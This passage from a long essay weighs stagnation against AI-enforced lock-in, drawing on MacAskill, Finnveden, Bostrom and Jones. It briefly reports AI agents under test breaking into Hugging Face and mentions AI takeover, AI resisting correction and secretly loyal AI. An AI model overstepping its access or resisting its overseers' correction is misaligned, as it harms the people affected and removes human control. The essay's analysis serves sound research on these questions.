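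The money involved in 2026 makes any single contribution even less likely to be decisive. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Fortune, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. An extra billion dollars from a government or charity would add about 0.1% to the commitments of that one company, which also has American and Chinese competitors. An extra researcher might have made a difference to a small and unfashionable field, but AI is now one of the largest investments in history.

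There are two better arguments that research could help. First, if a ban froze AI at whatever level it had reached, more research beforehand would leave people with more capable tools, perhaps good enough to keep the rest of science going. Second, published discoveries are hard to suppress, so research done before a ban would help later generations start again. Both arguments were stronger when AI could do less, because people already have systems that do a growing share of research and a large published literature on how to build them. The same discoveries would also make it easier for someone to break a ban secretly and without precautions.

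### Resistance, accidents and the effect of rushing

None of this would matter if governments were about to stop AI despite the money behind it. Public opinion has become less friendly. AP-NORC reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) that 64% of American adults held that view and 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. In November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five leading companies to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). After that month's midterm elections, Transformer judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need President Trump's signature.

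These are signs that the United States may regulate or slow AI, but they are weak evidence of a permanent ban. People who think AI is moving too fast may only want it to slow down, and neither an American court nor Congress can stop Chinese companies. A country that slowed down alone would also come under pressure to speed up again as its rivals caught up.

A serious accident could change this. Cappelen and colleagues argue that an accident is more likely to lead to a ban if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if nobody could easily have prevented it by adjusting the system. Too few people would support a ban after a very small accident, and very large accidents are less likely to happen. Even many deaths may not be enough. Cars kill more than a million people a year and air pollution kills about seven million, yet governments have not banned cars or the machines that cause the pollution.

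In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. AI was clearly the cause, but the harm was limited and the failure looked fixable. In her interview with Kokotajlo that month, Rodriguez suggested that OpenAI would learn from the incident and make another much less likely. California responded to the incident by suing OpenAI in November over inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). The incident has led to demands for safer development much more than to calls to renounce AI. A disaster that killed thousands of people might have a very different effect.

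If accidents are the most likely cause of a permanent ban, rushing AI research could make a ban more likely. Suppose transformative AI is ten years away and the chance of a permanent block before then is 0.3%, as calculated earlier. Spread evenly, that is 0.03 percentage points a year, so research that brings AI forward by a year removes about 0.03 points of risk. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance of a serious accident during the ten years, and that 2% of such accidents lead to a permanent ban. If rushing raises the chance of an accident from 10% to 12%, it adds 0.04 points of risk, more than the faster schedule removes.

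These numbers are invented, and slightly different ones would reverse the result. But they cover only the risk of a ban, leaving out any harm from the accident itself and any chance that humanity loses control of AI. Safety research does not involve the same trade-off. It can prevent the accidents that might turn the public against AI for good, and give regulators a standard that developers can meet. Someone whose main fear is a permanent ban therefore has more reason to fund safety research than to speed up AI as a whole.

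## How AI could itself fix the future in a bad state

Advanced AI might rescue humanity from a poor future, but it may also be the best tool for making one permanent. Safety research mostly aims to stop AI from escaping human control. Even perfectly obedient AI could ruin the future, though, if the people who control it use it to keep their power or values in place for ever.

### Why past regimes did not last

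Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the most detailed case for this in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by Forethought, a research group where MacAskill also works. They trace the fall of past governments to causes that AI could remove. Foreign armies conquer states, as they did Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years. Leaders die, and their successors want different things. New technologies help new beliefs spread, as the printing press did for Protestantism. Soldiers refuse orders or join a revolt.

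A world government that relied on AI would have no foreign enemies, and its machines would not die or rebel. Once it had discovered nearly every possible technology, no new invention could destabilise it.

Ending death would not be enough to make a dictatorship permanent. Finnveden and his co-authors cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Most dictators evidently fall for other reasons, so loyal enforcement probably matters more than long life.

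### What an institution would need to last for millions of years

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Finnveden and colleagues think AGI would be enough for extreme lock-in, even without superintelligence.

The institution would need a precise record of what its founders wanted. Written rules leave gaps, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think of a new technology. With AGI, the founders could store a whole mind that understood their aims, and later generations could ask it about cases the founders never imagined. Extra copies would protect it from damage. Suppose each copy of a stored digit has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being corrupted before the next check. If the system keeps three copies and uses the majority value, the chance of an error is about three in a million. With five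 copies, it is about one in a hundred million. Keeping the copies on different continents would prevent a local disaster from destroying them all.

The AIs would also have to keep acting on those aims. They would need to learn about a changing world, and what they learned might change their values. To prevent this drift, the institution could reload the original AI for every important decision. It could also present the facts to several copies in different orders and compare their verdicts, and have freshly loaded copies supervise the more experienced ones. Finnveden and colleagues consider preventing drift the least certain part of their case, because they cannot rule out every source of it. But if some argument kept changing the AIs' minds, a fearful institution could suppress the argument, stop all philosophical enquiry, or even halt technological progress.

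Finally, the institution would have to defeat its opponents. The paper assumes that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and give it the means to defend itself. The institution could then build loyal AIs that far outnumber people, and assign one to watch each person if necessary. In 2022, renting roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses cost about $10 an hour, and the price was falling. Natural disasters would threaten the institution less than they threaten us. Large asteroids and supervolcanoes endanger civilisation mainly by blocking sunlight, and machines could run on nuclear power until the dust settled.

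Under these conditions, Finnveden and colleagues are confident that an institution could last for millions of years. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, provided it spread into space and did not meet a powerful alien civilisation.

These claims are only about what would be feasible. Holden Karnofsky had earlier used lock-in to argue that this may be the most important century in history, but in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”* he called his treatment of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* explains much of the mechanism he left out, but it says little about how likely anyone is to use it.

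The mechanism also depends on people learning to build AI that reliably pursues the goals they give it. This might be easier for a dominant institution than for today's companies, because the institution would have no competitors and could use slow, thoroughly tested systems. If nobody learns to do it, Finnveden and colleagues think AIs with goals of their own would probably take over, which could be just as permanent.

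### From ten years in power to a million

MacAskill extends the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), responding to the view that, apart from extinction, nothing we do now will matter in the very long run because later events will erase its effects. He thinks AI could let civilisation settle into a lasting state despite its turbulent history, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably before settling into a slot.

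He prefers the term "path-dependence" to "lock-in" because the people in charge might remain free to change course but never want to. He imagines Stalin training an AGI to imitate him closely, then filling the government, police and army with copies. Rulers might also design their successors, or even their citizens, to agree with them. A dictatorship whose citizens were designed this way would need little surveillance, because nobody would want to rebel. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever claims them first could keep them indefinitely, even without a world government.

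None of these technologies has to exist when a regime takes power. A government that is secure for ten years could use that time to make itself secure for another twenty, and then use those twenty to gain forty more. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

An example with invented risks shows how powerful this could be. Suppose a government has a 10% chance of losing power in each period. If every period lasts ten years, it has about a 0.003% chance of surviving 1,000 years. If the first period lasts ten years and each later one is twice as long as the one before, the government has a 17% chance of surviving seventeen periods, which together last 1.3 million years. If the risk also halves with each period, the government has an 81% chance of never losing power.

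MacAskill expects events this century to settle about a third of the variance in the future's value (variance measures how widely the possible outcomes differ). He attributes most of that third to causes other than extinction or an AI takeover. The figure is his personal judgement. It includes the possibility that good values last, so it isn't a one-in-three chance of disaster. For example, he thinks the liberal ideas in the United States Constitution could persist for an extremely long time if American AI enforced them.

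### Surviving with a tenth of what was possible

Even without a dictator, a technologically mature civilisation might achieve only a small part of what it could. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) uses two illustrative figures that he says are close to his own views: humanity has a better than 80% chance of getting through this century without losing nearly everything, but if it gets through, the future will on average be less than 10% as good as the best humanity could feasibly achieve.

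If the chance of survival is exactly 80% and surviving futures average exactly 10% of the best feasible value, the future's expected value is 8% of the best feasible value. Making survival certain would raise this to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points. Raising the average value of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as making survival certain.

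MacAskill's average is so low partly because he thinks a civilisation has to get many things right at once. It might end poverty and disease but mistreat digital minds, divide up the resources of space badly, or create the wrong kinds of lives. He and Fin Moorhouse suggest one model in which the value of the future is the product of how well people do on several independent challenges. A civilisation that did 70% as well as possible on each of six challenges would achieve only about 12% of the possible value.

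People who think a good future is easier to recognise and reach will put the average much higher. MacAskill has also revised his own estimate, from below 1% in *What We Owe The Future* to nearly 10% and then to 5–10%, according to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), which he wrote with Moorhouse.

If he is even roughly right, advanced AI would make a great future possible, but most of the possible value would probably still be lost. Stagnation would be far worse, because under the October 2025 argument a world without AI would achieve only a billionth of the possible value, and an expected 8% is still 80 million times that. On the total view, never building AI would remain nearly as bad as extinction, although both would lose much less value than under that argument.

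The figures matter more to the question of when to build. The earlier example compared an 80% chance of a great future from building AI today with a 90.4% chance from waiting fifty years, and treated every success as equally good. Suppose instead that success achieves 10% of the possible value if people build AI today, but 15% if they spend the fifty years improving their institutions. The expected value is then 8% for building today and 13.6% for waiting. Waiting is still better unless the pause has more than a 41% chance of becoming permanent, compared with 11.5% in the original example. But if a dictatorship used the fifty years to catch up, and the average value of success fell to 8%, building today would be better even if the pause were certain to end.

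### When AI repeats our own opinions

People might also lock in a false belief unintentionally. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) considers what happens when AI learns people's opinions, repeats them to its users, and then learns from those users again.

In one mathematical model, each person estimates an unknown quantity from their own imperfect observations. An AI combines everyone's estimates and tells them the result. People treat the result as independent evidence, although it partly consists of their own earlier opinions. They become too confident, and the AI then learns from their overconfidence.

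Let *n* be the number of people, *a* the weight the AI gives to each person's opinion, and *b* the weight each person gives to the AI's. Every trip around the loop multiplies the borrowed confidence by *n* × *a* × *b*. If this product is 0.9, the borrowed confidence fades to 35% of its original strength after ten trips, and everyone eventually reaches the truth. If it is 1.1, the borrowed confidence grows exponentially, reaching 2.6 times its original strength after ten trips. New observations arrive only at a steady rate, so they never outweigh the early errors, and the group becomes certain of something false. With 100 people, this happens whenever both weights are above 0.1. In larger groups people may give each opinion less weight, so a large population does not necessarily push the product above 1.

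Qiu and colleagues then simulated the process in ordinary language. A small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people with differing opinions about a controversial claim from the internet forum Reddit, such as that population decline will benefit future generations. In each round, the simulated people consulted an "authority" that had seen all their opinions. On all four claims tested, the group converged near one extreme. But the same model played the people and the authority, its instructions set how far each person trusted the authority, and nobody received new evidence. The simulation therefore illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show that real people would behave this way.

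To study real people, the researchers analysed 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users, recorded over a year on a website that gave access to ChatGPT. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in the users' own messages. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of the three model updates that the researchers could test. Among the most active 1% of users, the estimated effect of updates on variety was negative on all six measures, but statistically significant on only two.

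Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they are not certain why the drops occurred. A narrower range of ideas in one year of conversations is also very different from a false belief that nobody can correct. The feedback loop could weaken if people checked AI's claims more often, or if AI learned more from experiments and less from opinions. The loop is therefore a much weaker kind of lock-in than an institution that can defend itself, but it might narrow the range of values that such an institution's founders considered.

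### Stagnation and AI-enforced lock-in compared

Nobody has made comparable estimates of how likely the two outcomes are. The chance of a permanent block on AI was 0.3–3% in the earlier illustration, while MacAskill's figure of a third of the variance includes good outcomes as well as bad. History offers some evidence about motives. Attempts to halt technology everywhere are much rarer than rulers' attempts to make their beliefs permanent, which sometimes destroyed the alternatives. For example, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had vanished from Europe by 1350.

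To last, a ban on advanced AI would have to be accepted by or imposed on every later generation, while a group with AGI might need to gain control only once. But that group would first have to overcome every rival government and company, all of which would have strong reasons to resist. Neither a permanent ban nor permanent control by one group should be treated as the default.

An AI-enforced order could last longer than a static human society. For a regime to have an even chance of surviving a million years, its chance of falling each year must be less than about 1 in 1.4 million. In that time, a static human society would have to pass its values through more than 30,000 generations of people who die, disagree and forget. It would rely on schools, laws, taboos and police, and no government using these has ever come close to such stability. An AI-enforced order could keep exact copies of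 its founding values and use AI officials that never retire.

AI could also make stagnation last longer. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that stability could last for millions of years on Earth, because it is compatible with stopping all progress. A regime that feared change could freeze technology just after building the AI it needed to enforce the freeze. The regime would eventually perish with the Earth unless it had first learned to settle space, but until then it would be far more secure than a society that had merely lost interest in science.

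Which outcome is worse depends on the values AI locks in. On the total view, a spacefaring civilisation stuck at 1% of the possible value would still be ten million times as good as the stunted one in the October 2025 argument. Stagnation is better only if the locked-in civilisation has almost no value or contains more suffering than happiness. MacAskill thinks the people most likely to become world dictators are unusually likely to be sadistic or psychopathic, and might torture their enemies for entertainment. A stagnant society could also be cruel, but its cruelty would be confined to one planet.

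Stagnation is also easier to escape than an AI-enforced order, because one determined society might be enough to end it. People living under an AI-enforced order could change it only in ways that its founders had allowed, such as by voting. The founders' choices would therefore be extremely important, but stability is not always bad. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution might permanently protect basic rights, or prevent anyone from imposing worse values, while leaving everything else open to democratic decisions and moral reflection.

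### Whether AI would help people choose well

Optimists reply that advanced AI could also make people wiser by correcting factual mistakes, exposing bad reasoning and finding moral arguments that no human has thought of. But in *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this would lead everyone to the same values. People who agree about health and prosperity may disagree more sharply once they have both and must decide what else to pursue. They may also choose AI advisers as politicians choose human ones, to help them achieve their existing aims rather than question those aims.

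Greater wealth might make people more generous, because most people want only so much for themselves. But billionaires give away only about $50 billion a year, roughly 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return. With better technology, the very rich might also find new personal uses for their money, such as making thousands of happy copies of themselves.

MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about trade between people with different values. One group might want to turn the Milky Way into a comfortable version of the world we know, while another wants as much happiness as possible, wherever it is. If the first group took our galaxy and the second took the others, both could get nearly everything they wanted. AI could help find and enforce such bargains, which would remove much of the mistrust that prevents agreements today.

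But a group could use the same powers to make threats, for example to create suffering unless it gets what it wants. Trade also requires many groups to have something to offer. If a dictator controls everything, or a majority has banned what a minority values most, there may be nobody to bargain with. AI's benefits for moral reasoning and cooperation therefore depend on preventing an early lock-in, and they don't guarantee that one will be prevented.

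A global ban on AI would not necessarily be safer, because the regime that enforced it could itself become permanent. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes that major new laws and treaties expire unless people renew them. This remedy applies equally to a ban and to the institutions of a world with advanced AI. Thomas Jefferson thought that every constitution should lapse after 19 years. A more practical precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It started under interim agreements, which helped to persuade other countries to join the United States, and the members began negotiating permanent ones five years later.

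### Why the order of inventions matters

If a bad future could become permanent soon after AGI arrives, the outcome depends heavily on what people have prepared by then. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he expects AI-driven progress to be too fast and recommends slowing it. Governments would not make decisions faster just because technology advanced faster. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted little more than a day instead of thirteen. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American deliberations, said that with only 24 hours they would probably have taken much riskier actions.

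MacAskill wants the kinds of AI that could help people keep up to arrive sooner, including systems for forecasting, checking facts, negotiating treaties and reasoning about unfamiliar moral questions. *AI strategy given the need for good reflection* also gives higher priority to AI that supports wisdom and cooperation. MacAskill worries that privacy rules and slow purchasing will make governments adopt such tools too late, so getting officials to use them may matter as much as inventing them.

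Other work would make it harder to seize power. Developers could train AI to obey the law and refuse to assist a coup, and test it for secret loyalties to a particular leader or company. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers, so that no single supplier controlled the whole army.

Deciding how obedient AI should be involves a trade-off. An AI that always accepts correction from its owners is less likely to escape human control, but it is also what a dictator would want. An AI with good values of its own might refuse a dictator's orders, but if its values were subtly wrong, it might also resist correction. MacAskill wants researchers to work on both approaches, and thinks concern for the quality of the future is a reason to give good values more weight.

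MacAskill warns that many of his proposals may be mistaken or even harmful. Speeding up AI in democracies to keep them ahead of autocracies, for example, could intensify an arms race. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a reader's response, concludes that many of the proposals may have no effect but that on average they should improve the future.

Speeding up AI research in general is a poor substitute for choosing what comes first. Suppose AI able to replace soldiers and police is six years away, while reliable tests for secret loyalties are nine years away. For three years, someone could build an army secretly loyal to them. Doubling the speed of all research would shorten this dangerous period to eighteen months. Doubling only the speed at which AI becomes more capable would lengthen it to six years, because the robot army would arrive in three years and the tests would still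 take nine. Bringing the tests forward by three years would remove it without making AI more capable any sooner.

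## How much risk is justified under different moral views

Waiting for better safety tests makes advanced AI less dangerous, but it also leaves more time for war, disease or a permanent ban to stop humanity from ever building it. How much risk from AI is worth accepting to avoid that outcome depends on how much humanity would lose by never building it, and moral views differ enormously on this.

### A break-even rule for the total view

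Let *r*₁ be the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe if people build it soon, and *r*₂ the chance if they build it later. Let *p* be the chance that, if they wait, they never build it. Assume for now that success is worth the same whenever it comes, and that catastrophe and permanent stagnation are both worth practically nothing by comparison.

Building soon succeeds with probability 1 − *r*₁. Waiting succeeds only if AI is still possible at the later date and then causes no catastrophe, which has a probability of (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*₂). Building soon is therefore better if 1 − *r*₁ is greater than (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*₂), which rearranges to:

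*p* > (*r*₁ − *r*₂) ÷ (1 − *r*₂)

If waiting cuts the risk from 10% to 4%, the break-even value of *p* is 0.06 ÷ 0.96, or 6.25%. If waiting cuts it from 20% to 10%, the break-even value is 0.10 ÷ 0.90, or 11.1%.

Waiting risks a catastrophe from causes other than AI, as well as a permanent ban. At a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, the chance of such a catastrophe over fifty years is 4.9%. In the first example, building soon is then better than waiting fifty years if the chance of a permanent ban is above about 1.4%. For a ten-year wait, the threshold is about 5.3%. The earlier illustration put the chance of a permanent ban at 0.3–3%, which would justify the ten-year wait but leaves the fifty-year one in doubt.

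The break-even value depends heavily on the assumption that success is equally good at either date. If success after waiting is worth *k* times as much, the value becomes 1 − (1 − *r*₁) ÷ (*k* × (1 − *r*₂)).

| Value of success after waiting | Break-even *p* if risk falls from 10% to 4% | Break-even *p* if risk falls from 20% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% lower | Build soon even if *p* is zero | 1.2% |
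| The same | 6.25% | 11.1% |
| 10% higher | 14.8% | 19.2% |
| 50% higher | 37.5% | 40.7% |

In the first example, making the future 10% better justifies accepting more extra risk of stagnation than the entire reduction in AI risk does. So someone who agrees with MacAskill that most futures in which civilisation survives will fall far short of the best one should care at least as much about how people use the wait as about how long it lasts.

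The rule also assumes that stagnation is worth almost nothing. If a stagnant world had half the value of a successful one, and only a ban could stop AI from ever arriving, the first threshold would rise from 6.25% to 13%. If it had more than 90% of the value, waiting would be better even if it meant AI never arrived. But if stagnation is nearly worthless and the choice is between building AI now and never building it, the total view favours building it at almost any risk short of certain catastrophe.

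### The case for speed from people now alive

Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* supports speed without using *p*. In the paper's simplest model, Bostrom assumes that the average person now alive has about 40 years left, and that superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. Life expectancy would then be 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years.

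If launching superintelligence has a chance *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. He bases his comparison with risky surgery on these figures, since a patient may reasonably accept such surgery if refusing it is also likely to be fatal.

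This calculation leaves out stagnation and people not yet born. Bostrom postponed the analysis that also counts future generations, and he says in a preface to the version he posted online that it "might never get done". He warns several times that a pause could become a permanent ban, but none of his models includes that danger.

On these assumptions, never building AI would be nearly as bad as extinction for people now alive, since they would lose 1,360 of a possible 1,400 years of life. Extinction would be much worse for them than never building AI only if AI would have extended their lives by far less. But a two-hundred-year pause would be just as bad for them as a permanent ban, because they would all die before it ended, whereas on the total view a permanent ban would be far worse than the pause.

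Bostrom then models the option of waiting. He assumes that people have a 2.5% chance of dying in each year before AI is launched, and that safety research reduces the risk from AI by a fixed percentage every year. The best time to launch is when another year of research would no longer save enough expected life to make up for that year's deaths. If the risk falls by 10% a year, this happens when it reaches about 19%.

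The same formula gives a timetable for the total view if we replace a person's chance of dying with humanity's annual chance of permanently losing the opportunity. The table shows the best waiting times when the danger from AI falls by 10% a year.

| Danger from AI at the start | People now alive | Total view, 0.1% yearly chance of losing the opportunity | Total view, 1% yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
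| 10% | Launch at once | 22 years | 1.4 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 29 years | 8 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 38 years | 17 years |

The total view usually justifies a longer wait because a civilisation is much less likely than a person to die in any given year. If the yearly chance of losing the opportunity is 0.1%, launching is justified only once the danger from AI is below 1%. A short wait is justified only if that yearly chance is high, so a longtermist who wants to launch soon must believe that a ban or some other disaster is quite likely.

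Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have a system capable of general intelligence, because they can then test the system itself and use it to help with the research. He imagines very rapid progress for weeks or months, fairly rapid progress for about another year, and a slowdown after that. He therefore recommends building such a system quickly and then pausing for a few months or years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some cases the model's results favour speeding up the earlier work to reach the period of rapid progress sooner.

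This plan fails if nobody can pause before launching. Bostrom notes that a leading company could use its lead to take extra precautions, a pause that would end when a rival caught up. But he says that current leads are only a few months. If a company had to launch as soon as it could, rushing to that point would bring the danger without the burst of safety research that is supposed to justify the rush.

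The recommendations also change with the assumptions. In the basic model, if the danger starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, it is best to launch at once. If people also care 3% less about each successive year of life, it is best to wait 29 years. If, in addition, life after AI is twice as good as life today, it is again best to launch at once.

Treatments for ageing could make a larger difference. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, a fifty-year wait for advanced AI would harm them less than a ten-year wait does now. So a medical breakthrough from narrower AI would remove much of the reason to hurry on the view where that reason is strongest.

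### Objections to counting years of life

Bostrom notes that the danger in his models can also stand for the share of the population that a launch is expected to kill. One reader took this literally and compared two deals. The first is the original gamble, with a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of extending everyone's life to 1,400 years. The second kills 97% of people for certain and extends the lives of the other 3% to 1,400 years. The two are equally good under the simple model, although almost everybody would find the second monstrous. The reader added that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble is worse, because it would probably leave nobody, whereas the surviving 3% could have descendants.

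Bostrom replied that the model shows when launching would raise life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable, and that his later models include some of what it leaves out. He also suggested that killing a random group of people may be morally different from allowing technology to advance, even if the numbers are the same. The reader's deal would also give people very unequal lives, which some people object to even if everyone had the same chance beforehand.

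The reader answered that high risks are also acceptable under the more detailed models. For example, if the danger starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current value each year, the best time to launch under the timing model is after about nine years, when the danger is still 32%.

The objection succeeds against anyone who treats life expectancy as the only thing that matters, but it also shows how fragile the result is. In the best case, eight billion people would gain about 1.1 × 10¹³ years of life. The flourishing future in the October 2025 argument contains about 8 × 10²³ years of life. Even at a billionth of the weight of our own, those later years would count for about 70 times as much as everything people now alive could gain. Someone who added the two concerns together would end up close to the total view's timetable.

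Bostrom told critics that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might be one member of a "moral parliament", in which representatives of different moral views bargain with each other and no view wins merely because it involves larger numbers. Under that approach, the interests of people now alive have some influence on the timing of advanced AI but don't settle it alone.

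In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's choice of topic. He calls it a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, in which someone makes a bold claim but retreats to a modest one when challenged. He argues that readers come away with a case for rushing, while Bostrom can always say that he only worked out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for publishing this analysis first and postponing the other analysis to a later date that may never come.

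Häggström also doubts that the calculation reflects what people want. He expects that most people, if asked what risk of extinction in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would think the question mad and refuse even 1%. He offers no survey, but people certainly care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. Bostrom does consider concern for relatives and finds that it roughly cancels out, since grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake while the young may want an earlier one for their parents' sake. His argument about relatives doesn't cover concern for people who don't exist yet.

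In reply to other critics who raised this point, Bostrom observed that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations. This is good evidence that people care less about the distant future than about the present, but poor evidence that they wouldn't mind if there were no future generations at all.

### How much extra wealth is worth

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Charles Jones, working paper 2023, journal version 2024) considers AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone for each year that people use it. Americans' willingness to pay for safety suggests that they value a year of life at about six times their annual consumption. The risk from another year of AI is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of consumption (1% × 6), which is less than the 10% gain, so using AI for another year is worthwhile.

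As people grow richer, their lives become more valuable compared with further consumption. They should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, because the expected loss from the risk then equals the gain from using the AI. How soon that happens depends again on *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If *γ* is 1, people should run the AI for 40 years and become 55 times richer, at a total extinction risk of about one in three. If *γ* is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should not start at all, because the expected loss in the first year would be 12%, compared with a gain of 10%.

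In a second model, Jones treats the danger as a one-time risk at the start and compares using AI with never using it. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting. The first and last columns are Jones's own results and assume the economy would grow by 2% a year without AI. The middle column applies his formula to an economy that would stay at today's level without AI.

| *γ* | AI brings 10% growth instead of 2% | AI brings 10% growth instead of stagnation | AI brings 10% growth instead of 2% and halves the death rate |
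|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 44% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 12% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 7% | 26.5% |

People who expect stagnation will accept more risk, but not a reckless amount. The middle column also measures how bad stagnation is relative to extinction, because the highest acceptable risk equals the loss from stagnation divided by the loss from extinction. If *γ* is 2, staying at today's standard of living for ever is only 12% as bad as extinction. People who already live well have much more to lose by dying than by failing to get richer. On this view stagnation is a serious loss, but hard to call an existential catastrophe.

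In Jones's model, longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than greater wealth does. Death from AI and death from cancer are equally final to an individual, so a large enough reduction in cancer deaths can make up for a considerable risk of death from AI. This reasoning gives the model the same weakness as Bostrom's, because it treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people would reject this and accept less risk.

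Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the risk that is acceptable in the model. The acceptable risk falls if AI only makes people richer, but it can rise above 90% if AI also halves the death rate, because longer lives mean that more people are alive at any time. In a simple example, Jones shows that a utilitarian would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction to double everyone's lifespan permanently, since that would double the population. But this again assumes that the choice is between developing AI now and never developing it. Jones adds that it may be best to wait if waiting lets people make AI safer.

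Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, find that the acceptable risk depends even more sharply on the value of extra consumption. They ask what risk of immediate extinction a benevolent planner who discounts the future at 3% a year would accept for growth of 30% a year instead of 1.75%. The answer is 45% if *γ* is 1, 0.28% if it is 1.5, and about 0.001% if it is 2. They prefer values above 1, which fit most estimates of how people behave, and conclude that the world spends alarmingly little on AI safety.

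The lowest figure depends heavily on the standard of living at which life is worth nothing. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that level, so they are already very close to the highest wellbeing the model allows. If they consumed only 50 times that level, the acceptable risk at a *γ* of 2 would be about 1%, roughly a thousand times higher. The precise numbers are therefore unreliable, but the acceptable risk is low in both cases.

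Discounting also makes these models very different from longtermism. With a *γ* of 1, Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept fast growth even if it led to certain extinction, as long as extinction came at least 42 years later. With a *γ* of 1.5, the minimum would be about 196 years. A longtermist would reject both options, because accepting either would mean treating everything after a couple of centuries as almost worthless.

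Speed is not the only sensible response to danger in any of these models. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from the roughly $10 million that Americans implicitly place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual output per person. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount to spend on reducing the danger averages 8% of national output, even though the model gives no weight to future generations. In about a third of the simulations, the best amount is zero because the danger is small or spending does little to reduce it.

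### Priority to preventing suffering

The calculations so far allow happiness to make up for suffering. Some people think that preventing suffering matters much more than creating happiness, and a few think that only suffering counts. The flourishing future in the October 2025 argument contains about a billion times as much life as the stagnant one, so it would contain more suffering in total unless suffering became about a billion times rarer. If only suffering counts, stagnation would therefore not be a catastrophe, and might be preferable. But this view also makes it hard to explain why painless extinction would be bad, which leads many people to prefer a weaker version.

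In a weaker version of this view, a year of severe suffering might cancel out a hundred good years. A vast future would then be worth having only if severe suffering took up less than about 1% of it. If advanced technology could achieve that, for example by curing chronic pain and ending cruelty to animals, permanent stagnation would still be a catastrophe.

The break-even rule fails on such a view because some outcomes are far worse than nothing. Suppose building AI soon has a 90% chance of a great future and a 1% chance of locking in a civilisation as miserable as the great one is happy. If misery counts a hundred times as much as happiness, the expected value is 0.9 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.1, and permanent stagnation is better. If waiting cut the 1% to 0.1%, a later launch would have an expected value of 0.8, so waiting would be right however likely it was to end in stagnation.

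Fates worse than death also complicate the person-affecting calculation, and several of Bostrom's readers complained that his models omit them. If a bad launch could lead to 1,400 years of life as bad as the years after a good launch would be good, launching would be worthwhile only if the chance of the good outcome were at least three percentage points higher than the chance of this bad one.

### Whether we should create more people

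A more common view is that we should help people who exist or will exist anyway, but do nothing wrong if we don't create more happy people. This view appeals to people partly because it avoids the "repugnant conclusion". Growiec and Prettner explain that a planner who maximises total wellbeing may prefer an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living to a smaller one that lives very well.

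If nobody has a duty to create more people, it is no loss that trillions would never live because civilisation stalled. Versions of this view differ on whether it matters that the lives that do happen would be worse. The decision whether to build AI changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations a stagnant world would contain entirely different people from an advanced one. On a strict person-affecting view, stagnation does not make the people in the stagnant world worse off, because without it they would never have been born. It harms only people who would have existed either way, mainly those alive today.

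A looser view is that we should compare how well people live in each world, whoever they are. On this view, stagnation would still be a catastrophe if technology could make lives many times better, as in the earlier example of a society that cares only about average quality of life. The argument then doesn't depend on astronomical population figures.

### Tiny chances of vast value

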